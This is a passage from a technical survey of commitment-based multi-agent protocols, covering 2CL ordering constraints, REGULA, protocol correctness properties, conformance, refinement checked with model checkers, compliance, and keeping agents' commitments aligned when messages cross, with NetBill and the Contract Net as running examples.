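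These constraints bring back most of the fixed order that the commitment approach set out to remove. Constraint c3 rules out a free trial by forbidding delivery before an acceptance and an order, and c4 stops a trusting customer from paying early. The parties have little freedom left beyond rejecting a quote and sending either the acceptance or the order early. Baldoni and colleagues argue that 2CL keeps the flexibility of commitment protocols, but it does so only if the designer chooses loose relations.

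The action definitions are also faulty. A rejection deletes the customer's commitment to buy but leaves the merchant's two commitments open, so the merchant still owes goods to a customer who has turned them down. The merchant can't discharge this obligation by delivering the goods, because c3 forbids it. The remedy is to have a rejection also release the merchant, which the customer can do as the creditor.

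### Room for advertising

Baldoni and colleagues agree that state machines are too rigid and that a merchant should be able to advertise. But they think removing all ordering, as Chopra and Singh did, takes away the customer's guarantee of an answer. They therefore change the relation in c1 from "cause" to "response", which removes the "before" requirement, so the merchant can advertise without being asked but must still answer a customer who asks.

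| Run | c1 with "cause" | c1 with "response" |
|---|---|---|
| Request, then quote | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Quote, and no request | Violated | Satisfied |
| Quote, then request | Violated | Satisfied |
| Request, and no quote ever | Violated | Violated |

In the third run, the merchant does not need to send a second quote because its commitments from the first are still open when the request arrives.

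The same kind of change works in the Contract Net, a protocol in which an initiator calls for proposals to carry out a task. With "cause", every participant must answer the call and none may volunteer. With "response", a participant may also volunteer. With "before", a participant may ignore the call, which suits a conference that sends its call for papers to thousands of people.

The change to c1 is sound, but this version of the quote isn't suited to advertising because it commits the merchant unconditionally. If nobody answers the advertisement, the merchant ends the run owing goods. A price request binds the customer just as strongly. A customer who asks the price and then says nothing still owes a purchase, even though c2 leaves the customer free not to answer.

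Marengo's later version repairs both. There a request only records a fact, and a quote creates the conditional promises of the original commitment machine. It has four constraints:

- The quote comes before any commitment by the customer to pay.
- The goods and the promise of a receipt come before the payment.
- The payment causes the receipt.
- The quote comes before the payment.

None of these mentions the customer's request for a price, so the merchant can now ignore it without violating anything. This is the problem the constraints were introduced to solve. Adding "*request* has response *quote*" would restore the guarantee.

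Even then, the customer can't tell when the merchant has broken the rule. In *Constitutive and Regulative Specifications of Commitment Protocols*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues say that an observer can detect a violated constraint during an interaction, but a violated commitment only at the end. Early detection is possible for "before", "premise" and "immediate response". But "response" sets no time limit, so it has the same weakness as a commitment without a deadline. The 2010 papers do not represent time explicitly and leave timeouts to future work.

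### Would a promise do the same job?

A designer could try to guarantee the quote with commitments alone, by having the merchant promise to make a promise:

C(m, c, C(c, m, purchase), C(m, c, sold)).

If the customer commits to buying, the merchant must commit to selling. Baldoni and colleagues object that the merchant doesn't have to make the outer commitment, so the customer can't count on it. Constraint c1, in contrast, is part of the public protocol, so the customer can read it before the first message. Baldoni and colleagues call what it gives the customer a right.

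This objection is weaker than it seems, because a merchant is equally free to stay out of a protocol that contains c1. The merchant is bound by its decision to enter, and a designer can attach the outer commitment to the same decision. Marengo's own account provides two ways to do this. An agent can take on a commitment by adopting a role, and the start state of a protocol can contain commitments. Any agent that became a merchant would then owe an answer to a customer who committed to buying, and the customer could read this in advance too.

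One of the better reasons why the promise can't replace the constraint is that a commitment ends once it is satisfied. If the merchant advertises before anyone has asked, C(m, c, sold) becomes true and the outer commitment ends. If the offer then lapses and the customer asks for a price, the merchant doesn't owe a new quote. The "response" version of c1 does require one, because it applies in every state.

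The other reason, from Baldoni and colleagues, is that a debtor can discharge a conditional commitment before its antecedent holds. For example, a Contract Net participant can solve a task before anyone has assigned it. A commitment whose conditions are plain facts can therefore behave like "response" for a while, but never like "before" or "cause".

Constraints have a drawback in return, because the formula for c1 names neither a debtor nor a creditor.

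The constraint also seems to reduce the merchant's autonomy, since one agent's commitment now obliges another agent to make one. Baldoni and colleagues reply that the merchant accepted the rules when it took the role and can still break them. They compare this to a summer school whose official language is English. A French student who sees from a badge that a colleague is French may well break the rule and speak French to her, but he takes the risk that she picked up her roommate's badge by mistake and doesn't understand him.

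### Meals and parliaments

Singh and Chopra argue that rules about order are often mere guidelines, which don't affect whether an interaction is correct unless the parties write them into commitments. For example, people usually pay after eating at a sit-down restaurant and before getting their food at a drive-through. But if a diner paid early, or a drive-through clerk handed over the food first, nobody would say that either had done something wrong.

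Baldoni and colleagues argue that rules about the order of commitments must be binding, using the example of *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of procedure for deliberative assemblies. A member may speak only after the chair has given them the floor, and the chair may call a vote only after every member who wishes to speak has done so. If these rules were only guidelines, the chair could call the vote before the opposition had spoken, and the assembly would be undemocratic even though every commitment to hold a vote had been discharged.

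Both examples are convincing, but they differ in who is harmed when the order is broken. The diner who pays early gives up their own protection against a bad meal, and the clerk gives up the restaurant's protection against a customer who drives off without paying. The chair who calls an early vote takes away someone else's right to speak. An order rule is more than a guideline when it protects someone other than the agent that would break it. By this test, a NetBill merchant should be free to deliver before payment but should be required to answer requests.

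A binding order also lets an agent obstruct others by doing nothing. In Marengo's version of the assembly, introducing a motion commits the chair to calling a vote, but the vote may not take place until the member has either spoken or declined to speak. A member who does neither breaks no rule, yet the chair must then either break the order rule or leave its commitment unfulfilled. In the earlier version, the chair can avoid this by declaring that a member's time is up even if they have not started speaking, but it could do the same to a member who is still waiting for the floor. It would be better to treat a long silence as declining to speak, which again requires deadlines.

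### Order rules hidden in actions

Many commitment protocols already impose some order through preconditions on their actions, but the event calculus versions showed that a precondition doesn't stop another agent from sending a message too early. Baldoni and colleagues have two further objections.

Using preconditions to set the order of actions ties an action's definition to one protocol. If delivery has the precondition *paid*, a merchant that also sells on credit needs a second definition of delivery, even though delivering the goods means the same thing in both cases. A designer who wants to change the ordering rule must also find it among the action definitions.

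The second objection is that preconditions assume *regimentation*, which means making violations impossible. This works only if something stands between the agents, such as a server that refuses to pass on a forbidden message. The alternative is enforcement, which lets a violation happen and then deals with the agent responsible. A 2CL constraint lets the designer choose between the two.

Some other approaches keep order rules separate but apply them to actions. Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo, in *Constraints among Commitments*, give the example of a rule that paying by credit card must come before sending the goods. A customer who wants to pay cash can't take part until somebody adds a second rule, even though both ways of paying have the same effect. In 2CL the rule is "*paid* before *sent*", so the designer only has to define paying cash as an action that brings about *paid*.

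The separation works as long as the vocabulary stays the same, as Baldoni and colleagues state. Cash payment meets this condition. When Marengo changed the commitments that a quote creates in NetBill, however, the constraints that mentioned the old commitments also had to change.

### Making someone answer for the order

Singh and Chopra accept rules about order that agents have written into their commitments, but an ordinary commitment can't contain such a rule. *Commitments with Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and colleagues, 2011) removes this limit with the REGULA framework. Chopra and Singh co-wrote the paper, which brings together the two sides of the dispute.

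In REGULA, the conditions of a commitment can include sequences of events, written in the notation Mallya and Singh use for their rankings. For example, *referral* · *surgery* means that both events happen, in that order. Marengo uses this example to show that a rule on its own, such as one requiring a physician's referral to precede a surgeon's procedure, leaves unclear whether the physician has to act first or the surgeon has to wait. Once the rule is the consequent of a commitment, the debtor is responsible for it.

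That can be a heavy responsibility. A NetBill merchant that commits to *pay* · *receipt* is in violation if the customer never pays, because the sequence requires both events. REGULA therefore defines when a commitment is *safe* for its debtor:

- An agent has *innate control* over an event if it can bring the event about itself, and over a sequence if it can bring about all the events in the right order.
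- It has *social control* over something if an agent that controls it has committed to it to bring it about.
- A commitment is safe if the debtor has enough control over the consequent, or can make sure that the antecedent never comes true.

Suppose a member of an assembly commits to the chair to follow the sequence *ask for the floor* · *give the floor*. The commitment is unsafe because only the chair can give the floor, and might do so before the member has asked. If the chair makes the same commitment to the member, the member gains social control over the sequence and the member's commitment becomes safe.

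The chair's commitment depends on the member's in the same way. Whoever commits first is therefore at risk until the other commits, much as in Wan and Singh's circles of conditional promises. Safety also depends on the other agent keeping its commitments. A merchant whose customer has promised to pay has a safe commitment to *pay* · *receipt*, but if the customer breaks the promise, the merchant is in violation too, although it has a claim against the customer.

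Marengo criticizes REGULA for using sequences of events, which gives it the same cash payment problem, and for expressing fewer patterns than 2CL. REGULA adds a named debtor, which 2CL constraints lack. Marengo and colleagues evaluate REGULA on an extensive case study.

### Tools and case studies

Marengo extends Singh's generalized commitment machine to decide which runs a 2CL protocol allows. A run is legal if the generalized machine accepts it and it satisfies the formula of every constraint. Software can therefore draw a graph of all possible interactions and label the states in which an agent has violated a constraint or a commitment. The illegal paths stay in the graph so that a designer can see how violations might occur and decide whether to prevent them.

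The tools also include a constraint editor, built as a plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment, and a viewer that lets the user expand the graph one state at a time. Baldoni and colleagues describe the later 2CL Methodology, which guides designers in writing, specialising and combining protocols.

Each relation has its own arrow, so a designer can draw the constraints as a diagram. The diagrams are meant to answer a common complaint that declarative protocols are long and hard to read. Baldoni and colleagues point out that their Contract Net needs three constraints, while a rival encoding based on expected events has seventeen rules. A fairer count for 2CL is ten, because the protocol also needs seven action definitions.

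Marengo's thesis applies the language to the OECD guidelines on personal data and to MiFID, the European Union's directive on markets in financial instruments. Under MiFID, a financial promoter must check that a product's risk suits the investor before offering the product, and must supply the documents before the investor signs. Marengo starts from a sale protocol that predates the directive, then adds the new actions and the constraints that connect them to the old ones.

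This is a good test of the separation between meaning and order, because the law changed while the business of selling investments continued. It is weaker evidence on readability, because the person who applied the language had helped design it.

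## What it means for a protocol and its agents to be correct

Suppose a NetBill customer pays and never gets the goods. The designer may have forgotten to include a message for delivering them. The merchant's agent may be waiting for a message that customers never send. Or the merchant may have kept the money, although the protocol was sound and the agent could have delivered.

Correctness involves three separate questions: whether a protocol is well designed, whether an agent fits its role, and whether the agent behaved properly in a particular sale. A designer can judge the protocol from its published rules. Judging an agent's fit also requires a description of how the agent behaves, and judging its conduct requires a record of the sale.

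### Faults in the protocol itself

*Design time analysis of multiagent protocols* (Yolum, 2007) defines three properties that a designer can check before any agent runs the protocol: effectiveness, consistency and robustness. The running example is Yolum's version of the Contract Net, in which a manager who sends a call for proposals commits to answering any proposal, and a participant who sends a proposal commits to delivering the result if the manager accepts.

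A protocol is *effective* if the agents can always reach a state with no open unconditional commitments. The simplest failure is a commitment that no agent can resolve. If NetBill had no message for sending the goods and no way to cancel, the merchant would owe the goods forever through no fault of its own.

A protocol can also let agents keep acting without ever resolving a commitment. Suppose the manager accepts a proposal, but the participant can only delegate the task to a colleague, who can only delegate it back. They can keep delegating, but the manager never gets a result. To rule this out, Yolum requires that agents can discharge, cancel or release each unconditional commitment, or can turn it into one that allows this after finitely many delegations or assignments. Agents may still choose to delegate forever, but they no longer have to.

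Effectiveness is a weak property because cancelling a commitment counts as resolving it. A version of NetBill in which the merchant could cancel its commitment to deliver, but had no message for delivering, would still be effective.

A protocol is *consistent* if no run can reach a state that contains contradictory facts. In Yolum's example, a participant has committed both to sending a proposal and to not sending one. The two commitments can coexist, but the participant cannot keep both. If discharge is the only operation available on them, every run either reaches a contradiction or leaves a commitment open.

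Yolum concludes that an effective protocol always has a chance to stay consistent if agents can cancel or release at least one commitment in each conflicting pair. Yolum's theorem that such a protocol is consistent is slightly too strong, since an agent that can cancel a commitment need not do so.

*Robustness* concerns agents that fail to do their tasks, as opposed to messages that get lost. Yolum distinguishes two degrees of it:

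- *Recoverable*: at least one agent can notice a failure and put the run back on course. For example, an agent whose chosen delegate fails can delegate the task to someone else.
- *Fault-tolerant*: every agent can correct its own failure, so the delegate itself can pass the task on.

Recoverable protocols suit a hierarchy, where agents monitor the work below them. Yolum's Contract Net is not fault-tolerant, because a manager who has received a proposal but cannot answer it has no alternative. The six-message NetBill has the same weakness, since discharge is the only operation it provides for its commitments. The weakness may be acceptable in a lightweight program, as extra alternatives can make a protocol cumbersome for everyday use.

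### Computing the checks

Yolum's checks use a *commitment graph*. Each node is an unconditional commitment that could arise, and the arrows between commitments stand for delegations and assignments. Two more nodes mark how a commitment can end, one for discharge and one for release or cancellation.

| Property | Test on the graph |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Every commitment has a path to one of the endings |
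| Consistency | In every conflicting pair, at least one commitment has an arrow to release or cancellation |
| Fault tolerance | Every commitment has two paths to discharge that share no commitment in between |

The effectiveness test takes time proportional to the number of arrows. The consistency test compares every pair of commitments, so its running time grows with the square of their number.

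Giving every commitment two outgoing arrows does not guarantee fault tolerance. In Yolum's counterexample, all the routes to discharge pass through the same agent, so that agent's failure blocks them all.

The published search for checking effectiveness can wrongly report a problem when agents delegate in a circle. Suppose a participant can delegate to Ann, who can only delegate back, or to Bob, who can do the work. If the search tries Ann first, it lists the participant's commitment as both resolvable and unresolvable. Searching backwards from the endings would avoid this.

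The graph shows which operations exist, but not the order in which particular agents require them to be performed. A protocol can therefore pass every test even when two of its agents cannot trade with each other.

### Agents that cannot work together

Singh and Chopra describe Buyer-A, which will pay only after delivery, and Seller-A, which will deliver only after payment. Each waits for the other's message, so neither ever sends its own.

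Agents are *interoperable* if they jointly meet the expectations they place on one another. Singh and Chopra divide this into three properties:

- *Liveness*: the interaction makes progress, so that desirable states keep recurring.
- *Safety*: agents are ready to receive the messages that others send them.
- *Alignment*: whenever a creditor concludes that a commitment holds, its debtor concludes the same.

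Buyer-A and Seller-A fail liveness. Safety fails if, for example, a buyer is programmed to receive a confirmation before a shipment but receives the shipment first, because its program does not define the resulting state. Singh and Chopra assume that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent, so this problem is more likely with three parties, such as when a seller sends the confirmation and a separate shipper sends the goods.

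Agents can have one of these properties without the others. Buyer-A and Seller-A are aligned if they agree at every moment about what each owes, even if they are deadlocked. Two other agents might exchange messages smoothly but disagree about what commitment an "offer" creates.

Baldoni and colleagues extend liveness and safety from messages to any action with an agreed meaning. They express each agent's expectations as 2CL constraints on the social state, so a designer can check the meanings of actions separately from the behaviour. In the deadlock, both agents can agree on what payment and delivery mean, and only their rules about which should come first conflict.

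A protocol is *operable* if its roles are interoperable. It can fail this test by requiring a role to act on an event the role cannot observe. For instance, a protocol might require a merchant to ship once the customer's bank has approved a loan, but include no message informing the merchant of the approval.

### Whether an agent fits a role

In an open system, anyone who checks a whole group of agents for interoperability has to repeat the check whenever an agent joins or leaves. A protocol makes it possible to check each agent separately against its role, without access to the other agents' programs.

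An agent *conforms* to a role if it meets all the expectations that others place on the role and expects no more of them than the role allows. One role can conform to another in the same sense. The goal is *substitutability*, meaning that replacing an agent with another conforming agent preserves interoperability.

Singh and Chopra compare two protocols for a purchase. In Flexible Purchase, payment may come before or after delivery. They count both Buyer-A and Seller-A as conforming to their roles, but the two agents deadlock, so the protocol is not operable. In Prepaid Purchase, payment must come first. Seller-A conforms but Buyer-A does not, and any conforming pair can complete a sale, so the deadlock is Buyer-A's fault.

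It is debatable whether Buyer-A conforms to Flexible Purchase under their own definition, since insisting on delivery first seems to require more of the merchant than the role does. The verdict makes sense if one compares sets of runs. Flexible Purchase allows two complete runs, one with payment first and one with delivery first. Buyer-A accepts only the run with delivery first, and Seller-A accepts only the run with payment first, so each agent follows only permitted runs, but they have no complete run in common.

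A set of runs does not show which role chooses between them. Singh and Chopra therefore argue that a proper account of conformance has to cover the choices a protocol gives each role. An agent may narrow its own choices, but it must be ready for any choice the protocol leaves to its partners. If Flexible Purchase let the merchant announce which step comes first, Buyer-A would clearly not conform, because it refuses one of the merchant's options.

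Baldoni and colleagues divide conformance into two levels:

- *Constitutive conformance*: the agent can perform every action that its role requires. It may do so by a sequence of its own actions, for example by logging in to a bank and then making a transfer to carry out a payment.
- *Regulative conformance*: the agent's rules of behaviour do not conflict with the protocol's constraints, and do not restrict what the other agents may do.

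One example is a NetBill merchant that will make only one offer. The protocol lets the customer keep asking until it receives an offer it likes. By limiting its own offers, the merchant also takes this freedom from the customer, so it does not conform to the protocol.

Their constraints, as printed, do not quite protect this freedom, because the merchant's commitments stay open after a rejection. If the customer asks again, those open commitments already satisfy the constraint that a request must lead to a quote, so the merchant can refuse to make another offer without breaking any constraint.

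### Refining and combining protocols

Designers want to build new protocols from a library of existing ones. Mallya and Singh's *An Algebra for Commitment Protocols* provides a basis for this by comparing the runs that protocols allow. One protocol *refines* another if it is a more specific way of doing the same thing. For example, paying by cheque refines paying.

*Aggregation* combines protocols into a larger one. For example, a purchase protocol can combine separate protocols for ordering, shipping and payment. The designer must also combine their roles, so that the same agent is the buyer in ordering, the receiver in shipping and the payer in payment.

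Paying by cheque involves two banks and several extra steps, and the payer never transfers money directly to the payee. A step-by-step comparison would therefore treat it as unrelated to a simple payment. Singh and Chopra instead compare the commitments at the critical points. As with exception handlers, two states can count as similar even if their debtors differ.

Gerard and Singh's *Formalizing and Verifying Protocol Refinements* makes the comparison precise by requiring a *mapping* from the general protocol to the specific one. In Pay, their simplest protocol, the payer sends two messages, first a promise to pay and then the payment. In PayViaMM, the payer pays a middleman, who pays the payee. The mapping translates *pay* as "the payer has paid the middleman and the middleman has paid the payee".

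| Message in PayViaMM | *promise* holds | *pay* holds |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | No | No |
| The payer promises to pay | Yes | No |
| The middleman promises to pass the money on | Yes | No |
| The payer pays the middleman | Yes | No |
| The middleman pays the payee | Yes | Yes |

Ignoring the repeated rows leaves a run of Pay, in which the promise comes before the payment. PayViaMM refines Pay if every run of PayViaMM contains a run of Pay in this way.

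The commitments must match too. Gerard and Singh combine the payer's and the middleman's commitments by an operation they call *serial composition*, written ⊕:

C(payer, payee, promise, pay₁) ⊕ C(middleman, payer, pay₁, pay₂) = C({payer, middleman}, {payee, payer}, promise, pay₁ ∧ pay₂)

Here pay₁ is the payment to the middleman and pay₂ is the payment to the payee. The operation requires the consequent of the payer's commitment to entail the antecedent of the middleman's. The result *covers* the commitment in Pay, meaning that it takes effect whenever that commitment does, achieves at least as much, and includes agents who correspond to the original debtor and creditor.

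If a designer combines the two commitments in the opposite order, the test correctly fails, because the combined commitment would take effect only after the payer had paid the middleman. In Pay, the payer owes the money as soon as it has promised.

The payee is nevertheless worse off in PayViaMM. If the middleman keeps the money, the payer has still discharged its commitment, which was only to pay the middleman, and the middleman's commitment is to the payer. The payee is a creditor in the combined commitment but has no individual claim left against anyone.

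Gerard and Singh keep the individual commitments to show who failed, but their test still accepts the refinement. It also accepts mappings that group the middleman with the payer or the payee. A designer who cares who bears the loss therefore has to examine the individual commitments.

Refinement does not guarantee substitutability either. Singh and Chopra imagine a merchant built for payment by cheque that treats the cleared cheque as a receipt. A customer built for the general payment protocol would still expect a separate receipt. Substitutability therefore also requires what they call *compatibility*, which means that the roles of one protocol conform to the roles of another.

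Comparing sets of runs also allows a refinement to remove too much. Nobody could make a payment using a protocol that has the same roles and commitments as Pay but no messages. Yet under Gerard and Singh's definition, this protocol would refine Pay, because its only run is the empty one, which Pay also allows.

In *Refinement for Multiagent Protocols*, Christie, Chopra and Singh (2020) require refinement to preserve both liveness and safety. They prove that their definition of refinement preserves both for information protocols, which specify what information each message needs and supplies.

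With 2CL, a designer can refine the meanings of actions or the rules about their order. Baldoni and colleagues generalise NetBill by adding a branch for free goods, where the merchant sends the encrypted goods and the key without waiting for payment, then sends a receipt. A further constraint denies later updates to customers who got the goods for free. Making the constraints stricter would instead refine the protocol.

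### Checking every state

Checking these properties by hand is impractical because there are so many possible runs. A *model checker* is a program that tests whether a temporal logic formula holds in a finite model of a system, taking all reachable states into account. If the formula fails, the program can usually produce a run that shows why.

Gerard and Singh's tool, Proton, takes two protocols and a mapping and generates input for MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. One generated formula requires that whenever the specific protocol allows an action, the general protocol allows it too. Gerard and Singh prove that the tool's answers agree with their definition of refinement.

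Proton's evaluation consisted of 16 checks on ten protocols. Each check tested between 4 and 12 formulas and took between 0.6 and 3.6 seconds. Two checks used versions of NetBill and took 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. Proton confirmed 15 refinements and correctly rejected the mapping with the commitments in the wrong order. The protocols are small. The model assumes that messages arrive immediately and that all roles can read the same social state, so it cannot detect faults that arise when messages cross.

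El-Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues model-checked a larger version of NetBill in the workshop volume *Agent Communication 2010*, edited by Artikis, Bentahar and colleagues. In their version, the merchant can pass its commitment to a second merchant, and the customer can delegate payment to a bank. A merchant that withdraws or fails to deliver gives a refund.

They specified properties such as these:

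- *Safety*: the protocol avoids situations in which the customer has paid and the merchant will never deliver.
- *Liveness*: once the customer has paid, the merchant can either deliver and send a receipt, or give a refund.
- *Reachability*: delivery remains possible.

Three model checkers were compared on a laptop. Two of them, MCMAS and NuSMV, are *symbolic*, meaning they represent whole sets of states by logical formulas. The third, CWB-NC, is not symbolic.

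| Agents | Estimated states | MCMAS | NuSMV | CWB-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and merchant | 1,900 | 0.52 s | 0.23 s | 0.09 s |
| With a second merchant | 99,000 | 2 s | 1.11 s | 0.56 s |
| With a second merchant and a bank | 249,600 | 6 s | 1.98 s | 8.81 s |

The largest state count is the product of the state counts of the four agents and the protocol, so it may include combinations that no run reaches. The two smaller counts follow from the paper's estimates of model size. CWB-NC was fastest on the smaller models and slowest on the largest. This fits the usual argument for symbolic methods, but three sizes of one protocol are limited evidence of how the methods scale.

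The model also contains a version of Yolum's endless delegation, in which two banks pass the customer's debt back and forth. El-Menshawy and colleagues deal with it by a *fairness constraint*:

AG(AF ¬Delegate(bank)).

A means "on every path", G "always" and F "eventually", so the formula requires the bank to keep returning to states in which it is not delegating. The model checker ignores runs that break this rule. Yolum's test checks whether the banks have another option, whereas the fairness constraint assumes that they will use it.

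Proton makes a similar assumption by ignoring runs in which an unconditional commitment stays open forever. This is reasonable for comparing the correct runs of two protocols, but a successful check does not show what happens if a middleman never passes on the money.

Combining protocols creates new states, so the designer would normally have to check the whole combination again. Christie and colleagues built a checker for their kind of refinement and found that checking refinement takes less time than rechecking the safety and liveness of the combined protocol. Since refinement preserves both properties, the designer can check a general protocol once and then replace its parts with refinements.

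### Judging an agent whose code is hidden

An agent *complies* if it discharges its commitments, as others can expect it to. Compliance is separate from interoperability. A buyer's agent may handle every message correctly, agree that it owes the money, and still refuse to pay.

Singh and Chopra state that one can verify compliance for a specific run but cannot prove it in general for an open system. A proof would require every agent's specification and the assumption that the environment behaves as expected. The other properties depend only on specifications, so designers can check them in advance if the specifications are available. Observers have to judge compliance by what the agents do. In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999), Venkatraman and Singh developed a way to test an agent's behaviour against a commitment protocol written in temporal logic.

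In a sale between two parties, the creditor eventually learns whether the debtor has complied if the discharge is observable and the commitment has a deadline. With more parties, the creditor may never find out. Suppose a merchant promises a customer that it will give a tenth of the price to a charity. If neither the merchant nor the charity reports the donation, the customer cannot tell whether the merchant kept its promise.

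A protocol is *transparent* if every role can verify whether its debtors comply. The designer could make this one transparent by requiring the charity to send the customer a receipt, or by changing what the merchant promises so that the customer no longer needs information about a distant event.

Rules about order can reveal some misconduct earlier. In Baldoni and colleagues' version of NetBill, for example, a merchant breaks such a rule by sending the key before the customer pays. An observer who checks only commitments would see nothing wrong, because sending the key early still discharges the merchant's commitment.

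Hidden code also limits what outsiders can establish about conformance and interoperability. Suppose a merchant has shipped after payment in every sale so far. It may insist on payment first, as Seller-A does, or its customers may happen to have paid first each time. The messages are the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell whether the merchant would deadlock with Buyer-A.

Baldoni and colleagues require agents to disclose at least some of their rules of behaviour before an interoperability check. A model checker can then test whether the disclosed rules fit the protocol and one another, but not whether the agents follow them. A merchant can publish rules that conform to the protocol but run a different program, and the customer may find out only after paying.

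## Keeping agents in agreement when messages cross

In the machines described so far, the merchant and the customer share the same social state after each message, and the event calculus versions derive what holds from a single list of events. Separate agents have no such shared list, only the messages each has sent and received. Because messages take time to arrive, two honest agents with correct programs can disagree about what one owes the other.

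### One sale, two histories

Suppose a merchant quotes $12 for a book, hears nothing and sends the quote again. Meanwhile, the customer has rejected the first quote, which releases the merchant from its offer, and the rejection and the second quote cross in transit.

| | Merchant | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sends the quote | Receives the quote |
| Second | Sends the quote again | Sends the rejection |
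| Third | Receives the rejection | Receives the second quote |
| Conclusion | The offer is dead | The offer stands |

Each conclusion follows from the ordinary rules, under which a quote creates a commitment and a rejection ends it. If the customer changes their mind and pays, they will expect a book that the merchant does not think it owes. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) uses this example and a more expensive one, in which the merchant cancels its offer while the customer's payment is on its way. The customer concludes that the merchant owes the book outright, because they paid before hearing of the cancellation, but the merchant concludes that it owes nothing, because it cancelled before the payment arrived.

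These agents are misaligned, because a creditor counts on a commitment that its debtor does not recognise. Chopra and Singh do not count the reverse case as misalignment, since a debtor that recognises an extra commitment lets no creditor down. The extra commitment can still waste money, because a merchant that never hears that somebody else has delivered the book might send a second copy.

### Which party must tell the other

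Making agents acknowledge each other's messages can prevent misalignment, because both agents then see the messages in the same order. Chopra and Singh reject this approach because a debtor would need the creditor's approval to cancel a commitment, or even to discharge one. Another approach is to number every commitment. But if a merchant makes two commitments, each promising a different book for the same $12 payment, it has also committed to provide both books for that payment, and it is unclear what number the combined commitment should have.

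They instead change the rules by which each agent updates its own record. They make four assumptions about messages:

- Each message goes from one sender to one recipient.
- An agent sees the messages it sends and receives, one at a time, and nothing else. An outside fact, such as the weather, counts as a message from the environment.
- The network neither loses messages nor invents them.
- Two messages from the same sender to the same recipient arrive in the order of sending.

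Facts are also permanent. Once "the customer has paid" is true, it stays true. Only commitments are sensitive to the order of messages, because they can end.

The new rules compare commitments by strength. One commitment is *stronger* than another if it asks for no more and gives no less. Two books for $12 is stronger than one book for $12, and so is one book for either $12 or a coupon. Three rules then settle the crossed rejection:

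- A message that creates a commitment has no effect if that commitment, or a stronger one, has held before.
- A release or cancellation removes the commitment and every weaker one, unless a strictly stronger commitment is in force, in which case it has no effect.
- A commitment that an agent has released or cancelled counts as having held before, even if the offer itself has yet to arrive.

The merchant receives the rejection and drops its offer. The customer receives the second quote and ignores it, because the same offer has held before. Both conclude that there is no offer. The third rule covers the unusual case in which a rejection arrives before the offer it rejects, as when someone gets a group reply before the original email.

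A merchant that wants to repeat a rejected offer can put a new reference number in its terms or improve the offer. The rules also make some rejections all-or-nothing. A customer offered two books for $12 cannot reject just one of them, because the stronger offer is still in force.

These rules are not enough when only one party sees an event. Suppose Alice has committed to meeting Bob at the lake if the sky is clear, but she is in a basement. Bob sees a clear sky and concludes that she owes him a meeting, but she has no way of knowing. Chopra and Singh therefore require some agents to pass on what they learn.

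| What happens | Who must act | Message |
|---|---|---|
| The creditor learns that the antecedent holds | Creditor | Tells the debtor |
| The debtor learns that the consequent holds | Debtor | Tells the creditor |
| The debtor delegates a commitment | New debtor | Creates the commitment to the creditor |
| The creditor assigns a commitment | Debtor | Creates the commitment to the new creditor |
| A cancellation crosses a payment, and payments take priority | Debtor | Creates the commitment again, now unconditional |
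| A cancellation crosses a payment, and cancellations take priority | Creditor | Releases the debtor |

Here, a debtor that delegates a commitment stays committed alongside the new debtor unless it also cancels, so the creditor still has a claim if the new debtor fails. In the earlier accounts, the new debtor replaces the old one.

The last two rows are alternatives, and the protocol has to specify one. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either, but for a sale there seems to be a reason to give payments priority. If cancellations take priority, a customer who has paid loses the claim to the book, which is unacceptable without a refund. If payments take priority, the merchant may have to supply a book that it has already sold to someone else, but it chose to make the offer. Either rule also gives one party a reason to cheat. If payments take priority, for example, the customer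 could pay after reading the cancellation and pretend that the two messages crossed. Chopra and Singh set this problem of trust aside.

Their theorem is that, under these assumptions and rules, any group of agents is aligned when no message is in transit and every agent has sent its required notices. The proof goes through the ways a creditor and debtor could become misaligned. A creditor can gain a commitment by receiving one from the debtor, who then knows of it, or by learning that an antecedent holds, which it must report. A debtor can lose a commitment by cancelling it, by being released by the creditor, or by discharging it. In each case a message passes between the two, and since no message is in transit, both have the same information.

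The theorem does not cover a customer that pays through a third party and never tells the merchant, because that customer has not sent a required notice.

### Keeping sales apart

The 2009 rules go wrong when the same two parties have more than one sale in progress. In *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2015) describe a merchant that sells a customer two books in separate sales, one for $12 and the other for $15. The customer pays for both. The merchant is now committed to delivering each book and so, by ordinary logic, has a stronger commitment to deliver the pair. If the merchant then cancels the $15 sale, the cancellation has no effect because the stronger commitment is still in force.

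The problem is worse if the cancellation crosses the payments and cancellations take priority. The customer must then release the merchant, but releasing it only from delivering the $15 book has no effect either. The customer has to release it from delivering both books, and so loses the $12 book too. If a million deliveries were outstanding, settling one cancelled sale would release the merchant from all of them.

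In the 2015 version, every fact and commitment carries a transaction number, and no commitment can mix facts from two transactions. Agents cancel or release whole transactions. Once an agent has seen a cancel or release message, no commitment in that transaction can hold again in that agent's view, so a late or repeated quote has no effect.

This also removes the need for messages to arrive in order. Enforcing that order requires storage and causes delays that some financial systems and small sensors cannot tolerate. But once an agent knows that any fact in a transaction is true, it may not create further commitments in that transaction. NetBill would need some renumbering to comply. If the customer's request is a fact in transaction 15, the merchant cannot answer it with a quote in the same transaction. A customer who receives unrequested goods can pay for them, but cannot first promise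 to pay under the same transaction number.

The new version also drops the requirement that no message be in transit, since in a busy market some message may always be in transit. Chopra and Singh check each commitment separately and call a state *complete* for a commitment if the debtor recognises it whenever the creditor does, unless the creditor knows that it has ended. They prove that completeness and alignment coincide, though this is close to restating the definition. Their more useful theorem is that if agents send the required notices and every message eventually arrives, the system can always move from an incomplete state to a complete one, unless a stronger commitment has meanwhile replaced the one in question.

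Chopra and Singh's approach in effect always favours cancellations over payments, although they say it avoids having to choose between them. If a cancellation crosses a $12 payment, both agents conclude that nobody owes anything, even though the merchant has the money. The rules also allow the merchant to cancel after it has seen the payment. The merchant cannot promise a refund in advance, because a commitment that mentions the payment belongs to the same transaction and disappears with it. The agents agree, but few customers would accept the outcome. Chopra and Singh leave a fuller theory of transactions to later work.

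### Protocols made of information

Alignment concerns only commitments, but some messages make no sense at certain points, whatever they mean. For example, a merchant cannot refund a payment that nobody has made. Most protocol languages deal with this by fixing the order of messages, which brings back the rigidity of the finite state machine and again assumes that all agents see messages in the same order.

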